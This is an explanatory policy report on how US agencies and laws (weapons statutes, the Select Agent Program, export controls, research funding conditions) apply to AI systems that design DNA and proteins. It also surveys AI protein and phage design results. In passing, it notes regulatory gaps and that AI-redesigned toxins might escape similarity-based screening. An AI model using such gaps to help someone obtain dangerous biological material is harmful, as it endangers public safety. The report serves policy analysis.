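# Which US agencies govern AI systems that can design DNA

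## Background: AI-designed DNA and the kinds of legal authority over it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write new DNA sequences, and some of those sequences work when a laboratory makes them. No US agency oversees these systems as a whole. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Department of Defense (DoD), the Department of Commerce and other bodies share responsibility for biosecurity, the protection of people, animals and crops against the misuse of biology. Congress and successive administrations built this arrangement to control physical things: dangerous organisms, toxins, laboratory equipment and the people who handle them. A DNA design is information, and whether an existing rule applies to it usually depends on what somebody does with the design next and who funds the work.

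### From a sequence to an organism

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units, written as the letters A, C, G and T. The order of the letters is called the sequence. A gene is a stretch of sequence that carries the instructions for a working part of the cell, most often a protein, and a genome is the whole sequence of an organism or virus. The human genome has about three billion letters, while the genome of ΦX174, a small virus that infects bacteria, has 5,386. Many viruses, including influenza and the coronaviruses, keep their genomes in RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, so government policies tend to use the term "nucleic acids" to cover both.

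Proteins are chains of amino acids, and cells translate DNA into protein by a fixed code in which three DNA letters specify each amino acid. Anyone with a protein design can use this code in reverse to write DNA that will produce the protein, so for most practical purposes a system that designs proteins also designs DNA.

Making a living thing with an AI system starts with training data, which includes sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements, much of it in public databases. A developer uses the data to train a model, adjusting its internal numbers (called parameters or weights) until it predicts biological patterns well. A user then asks the model for a design, such as a protein that sticks to a particular target, and gets back a text file. The file usually contains many candidates, which the user ranks with other software before choosing a few. These steps are in silico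 research, meaning work done entirely on a computer.

The user then orders the chosen sequences from a commercial supplier, which makes the molecules and ships them, or makes them in the user's own laboratory with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer. This step, DNA synthesis, turns the digital design into physical DNA. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body to the US government, calls it "a critical chokepoint between the digital and physical divide". Laboratory staff then put the DNA into cells, or into a cell-free mixture that can read it, and measure what it does. Most designs fail, and staff use the results to design the next round. The last stage is release, when the product leaves the laboratory as a medicine, a crop or a weapon, or by accident.

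Synthesis matters to the law because it turns a digital file, which can be copied and sent across a border in a second, into a physical sample held by someone at a known address. The federal screening policy of November 2026 applies at this step. As the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains, the policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of the AI models that produced the design.

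### Two classes of AI system, and the agents that join them

A biological design tool is an AI model trained mainly on biological data that predicts or designs DNA, RNA or proteins. RFdiffusion generates new protein shapes, and a companion tool, ProteinMPNN, picks amino acids that should fold into a given shape. Genome language models learn from long stretches of DNA much as a chatbot learns from text, and can write new stretches letter by letter. A general-purpose model is a large AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude, trained mostly on text and computer code. It can also answer questions about biology, write software for biologists and operate biological design tools.

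Biosecurity specialists have tended to worry about general-purpose and biological AI models for different reasons. Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a House subcommittee that general-purpose models could increase the number of people able to carry out an attack by supplying knowledge they lack (Pannu 2025, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). Biological models are often research tools for experts, and the fear is that they might make possible something worse than nature or existing techniques can produce, which specialists call raising "the ceiling of harm".

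Agents were already weakening the division when Pannu testified. An agent is a general-purpose model that carries out a task over many steps, running software and checking the results as it goes. The fullest demonstration in biology so far is Anthropic's *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), in which two Claude models received the names of 16 target proteins and designed small new proteins, or binders, meant to attach to each. A person chose the targets, supplied a cloud computing budget and later placed the synthesis orders, and the agents did the rest. They read up on the targets, picked the surfaces to aim at, installed and ran open-source biological design tools, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign of 24 to 48 hours.

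Two contract laboratories then made every design as delivered and measured whether it bound to its target. One target clumped together and gave no usable reading. For the other 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, and the agents found at least one binder for 14 of them. A recent open design competition had used one of the same targets, and 9 of its 245 new designs bound, compared with 28 of Claude's 90 designs for that target.

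The biotechnology writer Joe Horsman argues in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026) that Claude orchestrated specialist models that protein designers already use every day, rather than learning protein physics itself. The work was also expensive. Horsman put the larger runs at 12,500 hours on high-end AI chips, plus probably more than $100,000 of laboratory testing. These points are fair, and Anthropic was open about the tools. Horsman still concludes that the orchestration is the innovation, because it opens a specialist craft to people without the training. Anthropic first had to write that craft down in a prompt of about 16,000 words, which told the agents how to run a campaign.

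Rules that cover only one class of system have trouble when a general-purpose model operates separate design tools. The model may sit on a company's servers behind safeguards, while the tools are free to download and run without developer oversight. Keeping a tool's code private may not help much, either. In 2026, the testing group SecureBio examined an OpenAI model with the company's biological content filters switched off and found that it excelled at rebuilding published biological AI tools for itself (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*).

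### What AI design has achieved

The danger depends on what these systems can design, and the evidence on that has changed quickly. The National Academies committee, which DoD asked to assess the risk, considered three tasks of increasing difficulty. It judged that AI tools could already design single molecules such as proteins and toxins, and that a redesigned toxin might escape screening methods that look for resemblance to known sequences. It found the tools badly limited at modifying an existing pathogen to make it more harmful, and incapable of designing a virus from scratch.

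Parts of the committee's reasoning for the second and third verdicts have held up better than others. Laboratories can measure a protein's shape, and biologists spent decades depositing several hundred thousand measured structures in a public archive that models could learn from. How easily a virus spreads, or how ill it makes its host, is harder to record and depends on many genes acting together with the host's own biology. By late 2024 a public repository held more than 15 million sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, yet researchers had measured properties such as escape from antibodies for only a small fraction of them. Training a model on the sequences alone gives it very little information about what they do. The committee also cited the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. Although the data on these viruses are some of the best available, designers still had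 to generate large libraries of candidates and narrow them down through repeated rounds of laboratory work.

Someone still has to build and test any DNA that the software designs. The committee considered this physical work a remaining bottleneck that better models would not remove. The Congressional Research Service was still making a similar point in November 2026, that a design's value and danger are unknown until someone synthesizes and evaluates it.

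The conclusion about viruses held for about six months. In September 2025, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, by Samuel King and colleagues, described the first working virus genomes written by AI. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria and do not infect human cells. Using the bacteriophage ΦX174 as a template, the team generated complete new genomes of the same general kind with the genome language models Evo 1 and Evo 2. They had about 300 of these synthesized and put the DNA into bacteria. Sixteen produced live virus, and several of those outgrew the natural ΦX174 in direct competition. Pannu described the result to Congress as "an important proof-of-concept" for how researchers will use AI in designing pathogens.

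AI tools can now design something that replicates, but it is unclear how far this result extends. The team worked from a tiny, intensively studied template, and roughly 19 in 20 designs still failed. Testing was also very easy by the standards of virology, because bacteria grow overnight and a working phage kills them. Such a test can't show whether a new virus would spread between people. Nor does the phage experiment solve the data problem that the National Academies identified, which concerns human disease. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, found no published study in which AI had designed a novel human pathogen from end to end and a laboratory had confirmed that it worked. It also concluded that the barriers to turning a design into a physical organism are shrinking.

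General-purpose models have brought a further advance in the design of single proteins. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented proteins that its GPT-6 models had designed with reasoning and ordinary programming, work previously done by specialist tools. The counts here come from *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small binders for five targets. Specialist models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to make. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound, with at least one success on every target. The second test redesigned the parts of existing antibodies that bind the target. In one set 128 of 182 redesigned sequences bound, and in the other 179 of 272 did.

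The 10.9% is lower than the 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper and the 27% that Claude reached by running specialist tools. These comparisons are rough, since Claude's figure covers 15 targets and OpenAI's covers five, but they suggest that at the end of 2026 the best way for a general-purpose model to design a protein was to use a specialist tool. That may change. On a purely computational benchmark, where the task is to design a protein around a specified feature, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 had scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same benchmark.

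The sceptics' point about the laboratory still holds in one respect. Nearly three-quarters of Claude's designs did not bind, and nobody could have known for certain which ones without making them. But the experiments have weakened the idea that making and testing designs requires owning a large facility. Anthropic ordered its designs from two contract laboratories, which sent back measurements. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) described an automated laboratory, run with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which a general-purpose model proposed experiments, ran them and used the results to plan more. The cost of producing protein fell by 40%. Neither project involved a virus, which is much harder to build than a single protein. But as customers become able to order more of the physical work as a service, more of the burden of control falls on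 the businesses that take the orders.

### The kinds of legal authority

An agency needs some form of legal power to influence any link in this chain, and the forms differ a good deal in whom they reach. Criminal statutes, registration or licensing rules, and export controls rest directly on statutory authority, which an act of Congress gives to an agency and which binds private parties whether or not they take federal money. Two other forms work through the government's spending, and voluntary guidance is not binding on anyone.

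| Kind of authority | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal statute | Federal law makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon | Everyone under US jurisdiction |
| Registration or licensing rule | A laboratory must register before it holds a pathogen or toxin on the federal select agent list | Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent |
| Export control | An exporter needs a licence to send certain pathogens and equipment abroad | Exporters, with or without federal money |
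| Funding condition | Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers | Those who accept the money |
| Procurement condition | A contract to build a government laboratory may require the builder to screen every DNA order | The contractor |
| Voluntary guidance | The government invites AI companies to share the results of their safety tests | Nobody |

A criminal statute has the widest reach but is the least precise kind of authority. It depends on what a person intended, which prosecutors often learn only after the harm, and it gives no agency a reason to check on a laboratory beforehand. Registration rules do give an agency that reason, but only for the items they list. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond those of the select agent program,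 which covers only certain agents and toxins. A list of names is also poorly suited to software marketed for its ability to produce things nobody has named yet.

Funding conditions can cover far more, including a whole field of research, and an administration can write them without waiting for Congress. The usual penalty is loss of the money, which is serious for a university that depends on federal grants but has no effect on a company funded by private investors. The conditions can also affect people who never took a grant. For example, a DNA supplier that wants to sell to universities has to get certified. Their weakness is that a later administration can rewrite them. In July 2026, a new policy replaced the White House's 2024 policy on risky pathogen research, after an executive order directed officials to revise or replace it.

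Procurement conditions are narrower. Pannu noted that in December 2025, Ginkgo Bioworks announced a $47 million government contract to build an autonomous microbiology laboratory at a national laboratory in Washington State. A screening clause in such a contract would bind Ginkgo but not its competitors. The clause could still be very strict, because the government, as the customer, can refuse to pay for work that doesn't meet it.

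AI companies may voluntarily report the results of their safety tests to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates advanced models, but no federal law required them to when Pannu testified. Voluntary arrangements can still shape behaviour. For example, most large DNA suppliers belong to an industry consortium that has set voluntary screening standards since 2009. However, a supplier that doesn't join and screens nothing breaks no rule.

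A university laboratory with a federal grant has to order its DNA from a certified supplier, while a start-up without one can order the same design from any supplier, even though any danger in the design is the same. Either organization must register if it grows a pathogen on the select agent list, and commits a crime if it intends to make a weapon.

### Silo, overlap and gap

Critics of the present arrangement often complain that the agencies work in isolation from each other, that their powers overlap, and that there are gaps between those powers. These complaints call for different remedies, and one can apply to an agency even if the others don't.

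The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has standard definitions for some of these terms. In GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), fragmentation means that more than one federal agency, or more than one organization within an agency, works in the same broad area of national need and that opportunities exist to improve the service. Overlap means that several agencies or programs have similar goals, use similar activities or strategies to reach them, or target similar beneficiaries. Duplication means that two or more agencies or programs engage in the same activities or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries. GAO places the three on a continuum and treats fragmentation and overlap as possible signs of duplication, but not as faults in themselves, because a large or complex problem may call for several agencies. In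 2019, GAO advised the agencies that coordinate synthetic biology research to manage their fragmentation better by agreeing on roles and responsibilities.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) defined overlap with programs that deliver benefits and services in mind. For authority to restrict what people do, a narrower definition is more useful, in which agencies overlap when two or more have authority over the same activity. Two agencies overlap if both can set terms for the same DNA order, but not merely because both work on pandemics. Overlap may waste effort or produce contradictory instructions, but it may also provide a second chance to catch a mistake.

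A silo is an agency that sees and acts only on the part of a problem that its own mission and tools cover. Inspectors who check laboratories for listed pathogens, for example, work in a silo if they never learn what software designed the samples in the freezer, even if they do their own job perfectly. Sharing information may be enough to fix this. A gap is an activity over which no agency holds binding authority, so it can remain even if agencies meet every week. GAO's three terms all describe the opposite problem, in which several agencies work in the same area.

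Under that definition, voluntary guidance does not close a gap, however widely companies follow it, because it is not binding. A funding condition closes a gap only for recipients of the funding. The same activity can therefore be both an overlap and a gap. A university's DNA order may fall under the conditions of several funding agencies, while an identical order from a privately funded company falls under none of them.

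## Laws on dangerous organisms, toxins and equipment

Three sets of federal law apply to people who work with dangerous biology, whether or not they receive government funding. Prosecutors enforce criminal statutes on biological weapons, HHS and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) run a registration program for listed pathogens and toxins, and the Department of Commerce licenses certain exports. Whether each set of law covers AI-designed DNA often depends on a few words in its text.

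### The biological weapons crimes

Congress created the main offence in 1990 to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (section 175 of title 18), anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses "any biological agent, toxin, or delivery system for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life. The same penalty applies to anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organization to do so, or who attempts, threatens or conspires to do any of these things.

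The phrase "for use as a weapon" covers any purpose other than "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes", so a prosecutor does not have to prove that the defendant planned an attack. In October 2001 Congress added a lesser offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

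Section 178 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines a biological agent as any microorganism or infectious substance, or any "naturally occurring, bioengineered or synthesized component" of one, that can cause death or disease in a human, an animal, a plant "or another living organism". It doesn't list specific organisms. Read literally, the definition covers the bacteriophages that King and colleagues made from AI-written genomes in 2025, because the phages kill bacteria, which are living organisms. Since the definition is so wide, guilt depends almost entirely on purpose. The team committed no crime because its purpose was peaceful research.

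The Justice Department can act before an attack. The Attorney General can ask a court for a warrant to seize a biological agent that has no apparent peaceful justification. In an emergency, officers with probable cause can seize and destroy it without a warrant. The government can also obtain a civil injunction against a weapons offence or even preparation for one. In an emergency involving a biological weapon of mass destruction, the Attorney General may ask the Secretary of Defense for help. The department can use these powers only if somebody notices the problem and reports it.

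A separate provision of the U.S. Code bans anyone from knowingly producing, engineering, synthesizing or possessing the smallpox virus, whatever their purpose, except under the authority of the HHS Secretary. The minimum sentence is 25 years. The ban extends to any derivative of the main smallpox virus that contains more than 85 percent of the gene sequence of either that virus or its milder form. Congress itself therefore wrote a test of genetic similarity into a criminal law, but the test applies to viruses, not to descriptions of them.

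### How the Select Agent Program works

The Federal Select Agent Program, based on the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, controls who may hold certain pathogens and toxins, regardless of their purpose. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) surveyed the main federal mechanisms for overseeing biological research and found that only this one applied regardless of federal funding. HHS runs the program through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and USDA through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS).

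HHS lists agents that it judges could pose a severe threat to public health and safety. In August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* had 36 entries for HHS alone, including Ebola virus and ricin, and eight shared with USDA, including the anthrax bacterium and Nipah virus. USDA keeps separate lists of agents that threaten only animals or plants. The most dangerous entries, called Tier 1, are subject to extra security rules. The Act requires the departments to review the lists every two years.

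A laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent or toxin. The registration certificate covers one physical location, named agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. The laboratory must appoint a Responsible Official, who has to be on site and is responsible for compliance. It must also write plans for security, biosafety and incidents, and rehearse them every year. It needs approval before adding an agent or changing what it does with one.

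Each person with access needs separate approval. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) carries out a security risk assessment for the Attorney General, according to NIH's *Applicability of the Select Agents Regulations to Issues of Synthetic Genomics*. CDC or APHIS must then refuse anyone in certain statutory categories, including fugitives, people under indictment for a serious crime and unlawful drug users. They may also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of involvement with terrorism. "Access" includes the ability to get hold of an agent, so a colleague with a key to the freezer needs approval too. The program denied access to 18 people in 2024 (Federal Select Agent Program (2025)).

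The program regulates certain experiments as well as possession of select agents. A registered laboratory must get HHS approval before it deliberately makes a select agent resistant to a drug, if that could compromise control of the disease, and before it combines certain parts of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19.

CDC or APHIS must authorize any transfer of a select agent between laboratories in advance, and the recipient must be registered for that agent. The authorization lasts 30 days. The recipient must confirm delivery within two business days and report any package that is more than 48 hours late.

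Federal Select Agent Program inspectors can arrive without notice and copy any relevant record. The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). According to the program, it issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, taking an average of 19 business days for each.

CDC or APHIS can suspend or revoke a registration, after which all work with the agent must stop, and the HHS Inspector General can impose civil fines. Possessing a select agent without registration, or transferring one to someone the sender has reason to believe is unregistered, carries up to five years in prison. A person in one of the barred categories who possesses an agent on the HHS or shared lists faces up to ten years.

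### When the rules reach DNA and RNA

Select agents are usually whole organisms or toxins, but the regulations also treat some genetic material as a select agent. They cover nucleic acids that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. They also cover recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids that encode the toxic form of a listed toxin, if a cell or a cell-free mixture can make the toxin from them. A listed organism stays on the list after genetic modification unless HHS grants an exclusion for a weakened strain.

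The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of Select Agent and Toxin Nucleic Acids* (2017) narrowly interprets the word "can" in the rule on viruses. Genetic material is covered if it is an "immediate precursor" to a virus, meaning that a host cell could turn it into live virus with nothing else added. The rule doesn't cover material that first needs other components or processing, or the genomic DNA of listed bacteria, which is not infectious on its own. The guidance refers DNA suppliers to separate HHS recommendations on screening for orders that the regulations don't cover.

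Once a molecule passes the test, the laboratory must treat it much like the organism, with the same registration and security duties, regardless of who or what designed it. If an AI model wrote the genome of a listed virus and somebody made it in an infectious form, that person would need the same certificate as someone who had taken the virus from a patient. But the program applies only at a late stage, because a laboratory can hold material one step short of the threshold without telling anyone and must register only before taking that step.

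### One registration for two departments

HHS and USDA both have authority over the eight shared agents, which the regulations call "overlap select agents". This shared authority could easily lead to two applications, two background checks and two sets of instructions.

The departments avoid most of this by keeping matching lists and sharing the paperwork. A laboratory that wants to work with an overlap agent sends a joint form to CDC or APHIS, "but not both". Both departments back the certificate. Either one can then approve staff or authorize a transfer, and the FBI checks each person for both. Laboratories use the same joint forms to report a theft or receive a shipment. Of the program's 196 inspections in 2024, the two agencies carried out 53 together, CDC did 119 alone and APHIS did 24 alone.

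USDA and HHS also change the lists together. A USDA rule published on 17 December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people, from the overlap list, effective 16 January 2025. HHS published the amendment to its own copy of the list on the same day as USDA, which kept the two copies consistent.

The arrangement works because the two departments do the same job under the same Act. Each can license a laboratory, inspect it and withdraw permission, so it makes little difference to the laboratory which one handles its case. The rules also specify who receives each form, so the departments don't have to negotiate every case. An agency that controls research grants and an agency that licenses exports could not share work this way, because neither can exercise the other's power.

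The settlement applies only within the program, so the form CDC and APHIS share has no effect on other inspectors. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* describes laboratories inspected by many offices, which ask the same questions on different timetables. The commission, a bipartisan body of eleven that included four sitting members of Congress, attributed this to fragmented leadership.

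### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a numbered list of goods, software and know-how that may need an export licence. The biological entries largely follow the decisions of the Australia Group, a forum in which 42 countries and the European Union agree on common controls. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item and its destination.

These entries cover more genetic material than the Select Agent Program does. Entry 1C353 controls genetic elements, including genomes, plasmids (small rings of DNA) and vectors, whether natural, modified or chemically synthesized, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Export Control Classification Number (ECCN): 1C353*. *Reference Material and Related Resources*, from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, states that exporters need licences for "reading-frame length" sequences from listed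 pathogens, meaning stretches long enough to code for a protein. Such a fragment may be far from able to produce a virus, so a laboratory could need a licence to send abroad DNA that it can keep in the US without registering.

Commerce extended the entry again in 2023. Until then, the controls on viral genetic elements had referred only to the risk from the nucleic acid sequence itself. The new text also covers any gene or translated product specific to a controlled virus, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023). The same rule added four marine toxins to the controls and removed cholera toxin.

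Equipment has its own entries, including 2B352.j, which covers DNA assemblers and synthesizers that are at least partly automated and designed to make continuous strands above a set length, according to the law news service JD Supra. In October 2021, Commerce added entry 2D352 for the software used with this equipment. It explained in the Federal Register (2021) that someone could use such software to generate pathogens and toxins without acquiring a controlled organism or piece of DNA. The current concern about AI design is similar, but Commerce added the entry before AI models could write a working genome.

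The software needs an export licence for chemical and biological weapons reasons and for anti-terrorism reasons, though exports to Australia Group countries generally don't need one. A related entry covers the technology for developing the software.

### Four hard cases

AI can design things that the drafters of these laws had little reason to consider. The table shows how the three bodies of law apply to them, excluding the separate June 2026 export controls on AI models.

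| Item | Weapons crimes | Select agent rules | Biological export entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital sequence file | Not an agent, but using one to help a weapons program can be a crime | No | Possibly, as technology for making a listed item |
| A model's weights | Not an agent, but the same rule on help applies | No | Not as synthesizer software, in the ordinary case |
| Designed organism unlike anything listed | Yes, unless the purpose is peaceful | No | No entry names it |
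| Software that drives a synthesizer | Not a delivery system, but the same rule on help applies | No | Yes, if it meets both parts of entry 2D352 |

A sequence file does not meet the weapons definition because a biological agent has to be "capable of causing" harm, and a text file can't infect anyone. The word "develops" is more open to argument. A person who writes a viral genome on a computer, intending to build a weapon from it, has arguably begun to develop one, and may be guilty of an attempt if the work goes far enough. In either case the prosecutor needs evidence of intent, because a vaccine researcher can lawfully have an identical file.

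The Select Agent Program's guidance lists "select agent nucleic acid sequence information" as an example of material the program does not regulate. A registered laboratory must restrict access to its files about select agents, but that duty comes with registration, so a software company with no laboratory does not have it, even if it holds the same files.

Export law is less clear. The entry for synthesizer software refers exporters to another entry, 1E001, for the "technology" to develop or produce controlled genetic elements. An unpublished file with the information needed to make such an element might qualify as that technology. But export rules generally exempt published information, and many pathogen genomes have been in public databases for years.

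Model weights are a step further from a weapon than a sequence file, because they are numbers from which a user might or might not obtain a harmful design. The statute could apply to a developer through the words "knowingly assists". Someone who trains a model for a group they know is building a biological weapon would be at serious risk of prosecution. A developer who publishes an open-weight model, aware only that some unknown person might misuse it, would be much harder to prosecute, since it is hard to say which organization that developer knowingly assisted. The statute mentions help to "a foreign state or any organization", so a case about help to a lone individual would have to rest on conspiracy or on general federal law about aiding a crime.

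The weights of a typical biological design tool don't fit entry 2D352 either. The entry covers software "designed for" the listed synthesizers, and a genome language model is designed to work without one. The software must also be capable of "designing and building" genetic elements, and the model can only design them.

The laws differ most in how they treat designed organisms. Suppose an AI model writes the genome of a virus that can make people ill and has no close relative on any list. As far as published research shows, this example is still hypothetical. The weapons statute clearly covers the virus, because it applies to "any microorganism" capable of causing disease. The Select Agent Program doesn't cover it. The virus isn't on the program's list, and it isn't a "genetically modified" version of a listed agent, because nobody started from one. A privately funded laboratory with a peaceful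 purpose could make and keep the virus without registering, and federal inspectors would have no reason under the program to visit. The export entries also don't cover the virus if none of its genes is specific to a controlled organism, though separate rules on weapons-related uses can require a licence for unlisted items.

A virus that combines genes from listed and unlisted relatives is harder to classify. The Select Agent Program advises careful review and encourages laboratories to submit such cases, but laboratories remain responsible for deciding whether the virus is a select agent. Redesigned toxins are a more pressing problem, because the National Academies judged in 2025 that AI tools could already design toxins. The regulations define "toxin" to include derivatives, but the list names particular toxins, mostly without stating how much a molecule can differ from a named toxin and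 still count as that toxin.

Software that drives a synthesizer is the only one of the four items that a biological rule names directly. Base's *ECCN 2D352* reproduces the current wording of entry 2D352, which is the same as in 2021. The software must be "designed for" synthesizers under entry 2B352.j and "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". Many programs will meet only one of these requirements. For example, a simple driver that makes whatever sequence it receives is designed for the machine, but does not obviously design anything. Commerce's explanation of the rule focused on software used to operate synthesizers, which suggests that Commerce would read the entry broadly.

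Commerce had proposed the entry in November 2020, and one commenter objected that "capable of" might catch products whose makers had never intended or noticed the capability. Commerce replied in the final rule that controlling only software designed to generate pathogens and toxins would have been "far too narrow". A general-purpose model is not designed for synthesizers, but a company might write a program that connects the model to a benchtop synthesizer, turns a user's request into a sequence and starts the run. The rule did not discuss such programs, but they could meet both parts of its broadly worded entry.

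Even then, a licence is required only for exports, so a customer in Ohio can buy a benchtop synthesizer and its software from a company in California without applying to Commerce. Another commenter warned that users might hack such machines to bypass their built-in safety screening. The new entry makes the software harder to obtain in some foreign countries but does not reduce that risk within the United States.

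### The case for lists, and the case against

Regulation by list has practical advantages, although the designed virus is the standard argument against it. A laboratory manager can read the select agent list in a few minutes and know whether the rules apply, and inspectors know what to look for. Prosecutors of an unregistered laboratory must show that it knowingly possessed the agent, which is much easier than showing that it intended to make a weapon. The rules also burden few people. A biologist who never works with a listed agent has nothing to file, and a hospital laboratory that finds one in a patient's sample can usually avoid registration by reporting it and then destroying or transferring it within seven days.

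A list can also describe what it covers instead of naming it. The entry for conotoxins, poisons from sea snails, specifies a pattern of amino acids in which some positions are fixed and others can vary, so it covers any molecule that fits the pattern, even one nobody has seen before. The 85 percent rule for smallpox works similarly. Entries like these could cover some AI redesigns of known threats, although a designer could still produce something outside the pattern.

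The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology accepts that lists are a good starting point, but says they suit hazards whose danger researchers already understand and "work less well for emerging or poorly understood risks". It adds that list-based policies are especially likely to fall behind the technology, and that the government does not routinely check how well they work. In a 2026 briefing paper, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that the program encourages scientists to assume that research without a select agent raises no security concerns.

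The program's history partly supports the critics. SARS caused an international outbreak in 2003, but HHS did not add its virus to the list until October 2012. The government listed combinations of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses faster, in November 2021, less than two years into the pandemic. Broader revisions have been slow. In January 2024, the Federal Register (2024) published a proposal for wider changes to the program, including a new requirement on restricted experiments. The USDA rule that December covered only removals from the list, and HHS's section on restricted experiments still had its 2021 wording in August 2026.

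Lists can also fail for clerical reasons. In 2004 Congress tied the crime of illegal possession to two numbered sections of the HHS regulations. When HHS issued its final rules the next year, it put its list of agents, which included Ebola and ricin, in a section that the statute did not mention. Congress corrected the reference 14 years later, in 2019.

The commission is right about unfamiliar organisms, and faster updates would not fully solve the problem, because HHS can't list a virus that nobody has identified. A registration program could instead define organisms by what they can do, as the weapons statute does, but it would then cover every laboratory that grows something capable of causing disease, including many hospitals and university teaching laboratories. Exempting the milder organisms would require either a list of exemptions or a test of how dangerous each organism is.

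A test would be especially difficult to apply to AI designs, because a sequence alone gives little information about how a virus will behave. A laboratory with a new design may therefore be unable to tell whether it needs to register until it has made and studied the organism. By then, it would already possess the organism that registration was supposed to control.

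## Conditions on federally funded research

An agency that pays for research can question an experiment before anyone does it, and can refuse the money without first proving that the organism would be dangerous. This makes grants an attractive way to oversee new organisms that are not on any list. The federal government has attached safety rules to its research money for about half a century, and the rules have grown from instructions on handling DNA into bans on whole classes of experiment. They apply only to people and institutions that take the money, and they have never required anyone to get approval just to design a dangerous organism on a computer.

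### From recombinant DNA to dual-use research

The NIH Guidelines are the oldest of these conditions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of HHS that funds most federal biomedical research, first issued them in 1976, soon after biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They set safety and containment practices for work with recombinant (spliced) or synthetic DNA and RNA. An institution that NIH supports must have a biosafety committee to review such work, and must report significant accidents to NIH within 30 days. NIH (2026) describes the Guidelines as "a term and condition of award", so ignoring them is not a crime, but it puts an institution's funding at risk.

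NIH now plans to replace these rules. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026), released in August, would extend them to natural pathogens and toxins. It would also cover research that NIH did not fund if the institution receives NIH money. Comments closed on 19 October, and the changes would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. The draft applies to research "in laboratory settings", so it would not cover computational design.

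Biosafety rules deal mainly with accidents. Other policies cover dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate research that might produce knowledge or organisms someone could misuse. In 2012, two studies described changes to the H5N1 bird flu virus that let it spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. The government issued dual-use policies in 2012 and 2014 for certain experiments on a short list of agents and toxins. In late 2014 it also paused funding for some work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. A 2017 policy added a review by senior officials for research expected to create or use pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning pathogens altered to spread more easily or cause worse disease.

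In 2023 GAO found gaps in the HHS version of that review that might let risky research escape proper oversight. In May 2024 the White House combined the separate systems into a single U.S. Government policy with two categories. Category 1 covered dual-use research of concern. Category 2, which required a higher level of review, covered the enhanced pathogens. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) considered the policy a major step forward and noted that it was the result of more than two years of discussion.

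### Executive Order 14292 and its deadlines

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had prepared for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), directing the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace the policy.

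The order also directed OSTP to write guidance for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH moved quickly. Its notice of 18 June gave institutions until 30 June to review their whole portfolios and report any project that fitted the description (Elliott 2025). The White House was much slower with the permanent rules, as the table shows.

| Task | Due | Result |
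|---|---|---|
| Replace the rules on screening DNA orders | 3 August 2025 | Issued 5 November 2026, 15 months late |
| Replace the 2024 dual-use policy | 2 September 2025 | Issued 20 July 2026, over ten months late |
| Produce a strategy for research without federal money, and propose any legislation it needs | 1 November 2025 | Still a task for a working group in July 2026 |

In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still could not establish the status of the first two. Because of the delay, a research suspension that was supposed to last a few months went on for more than a year. NIH and other funders had paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

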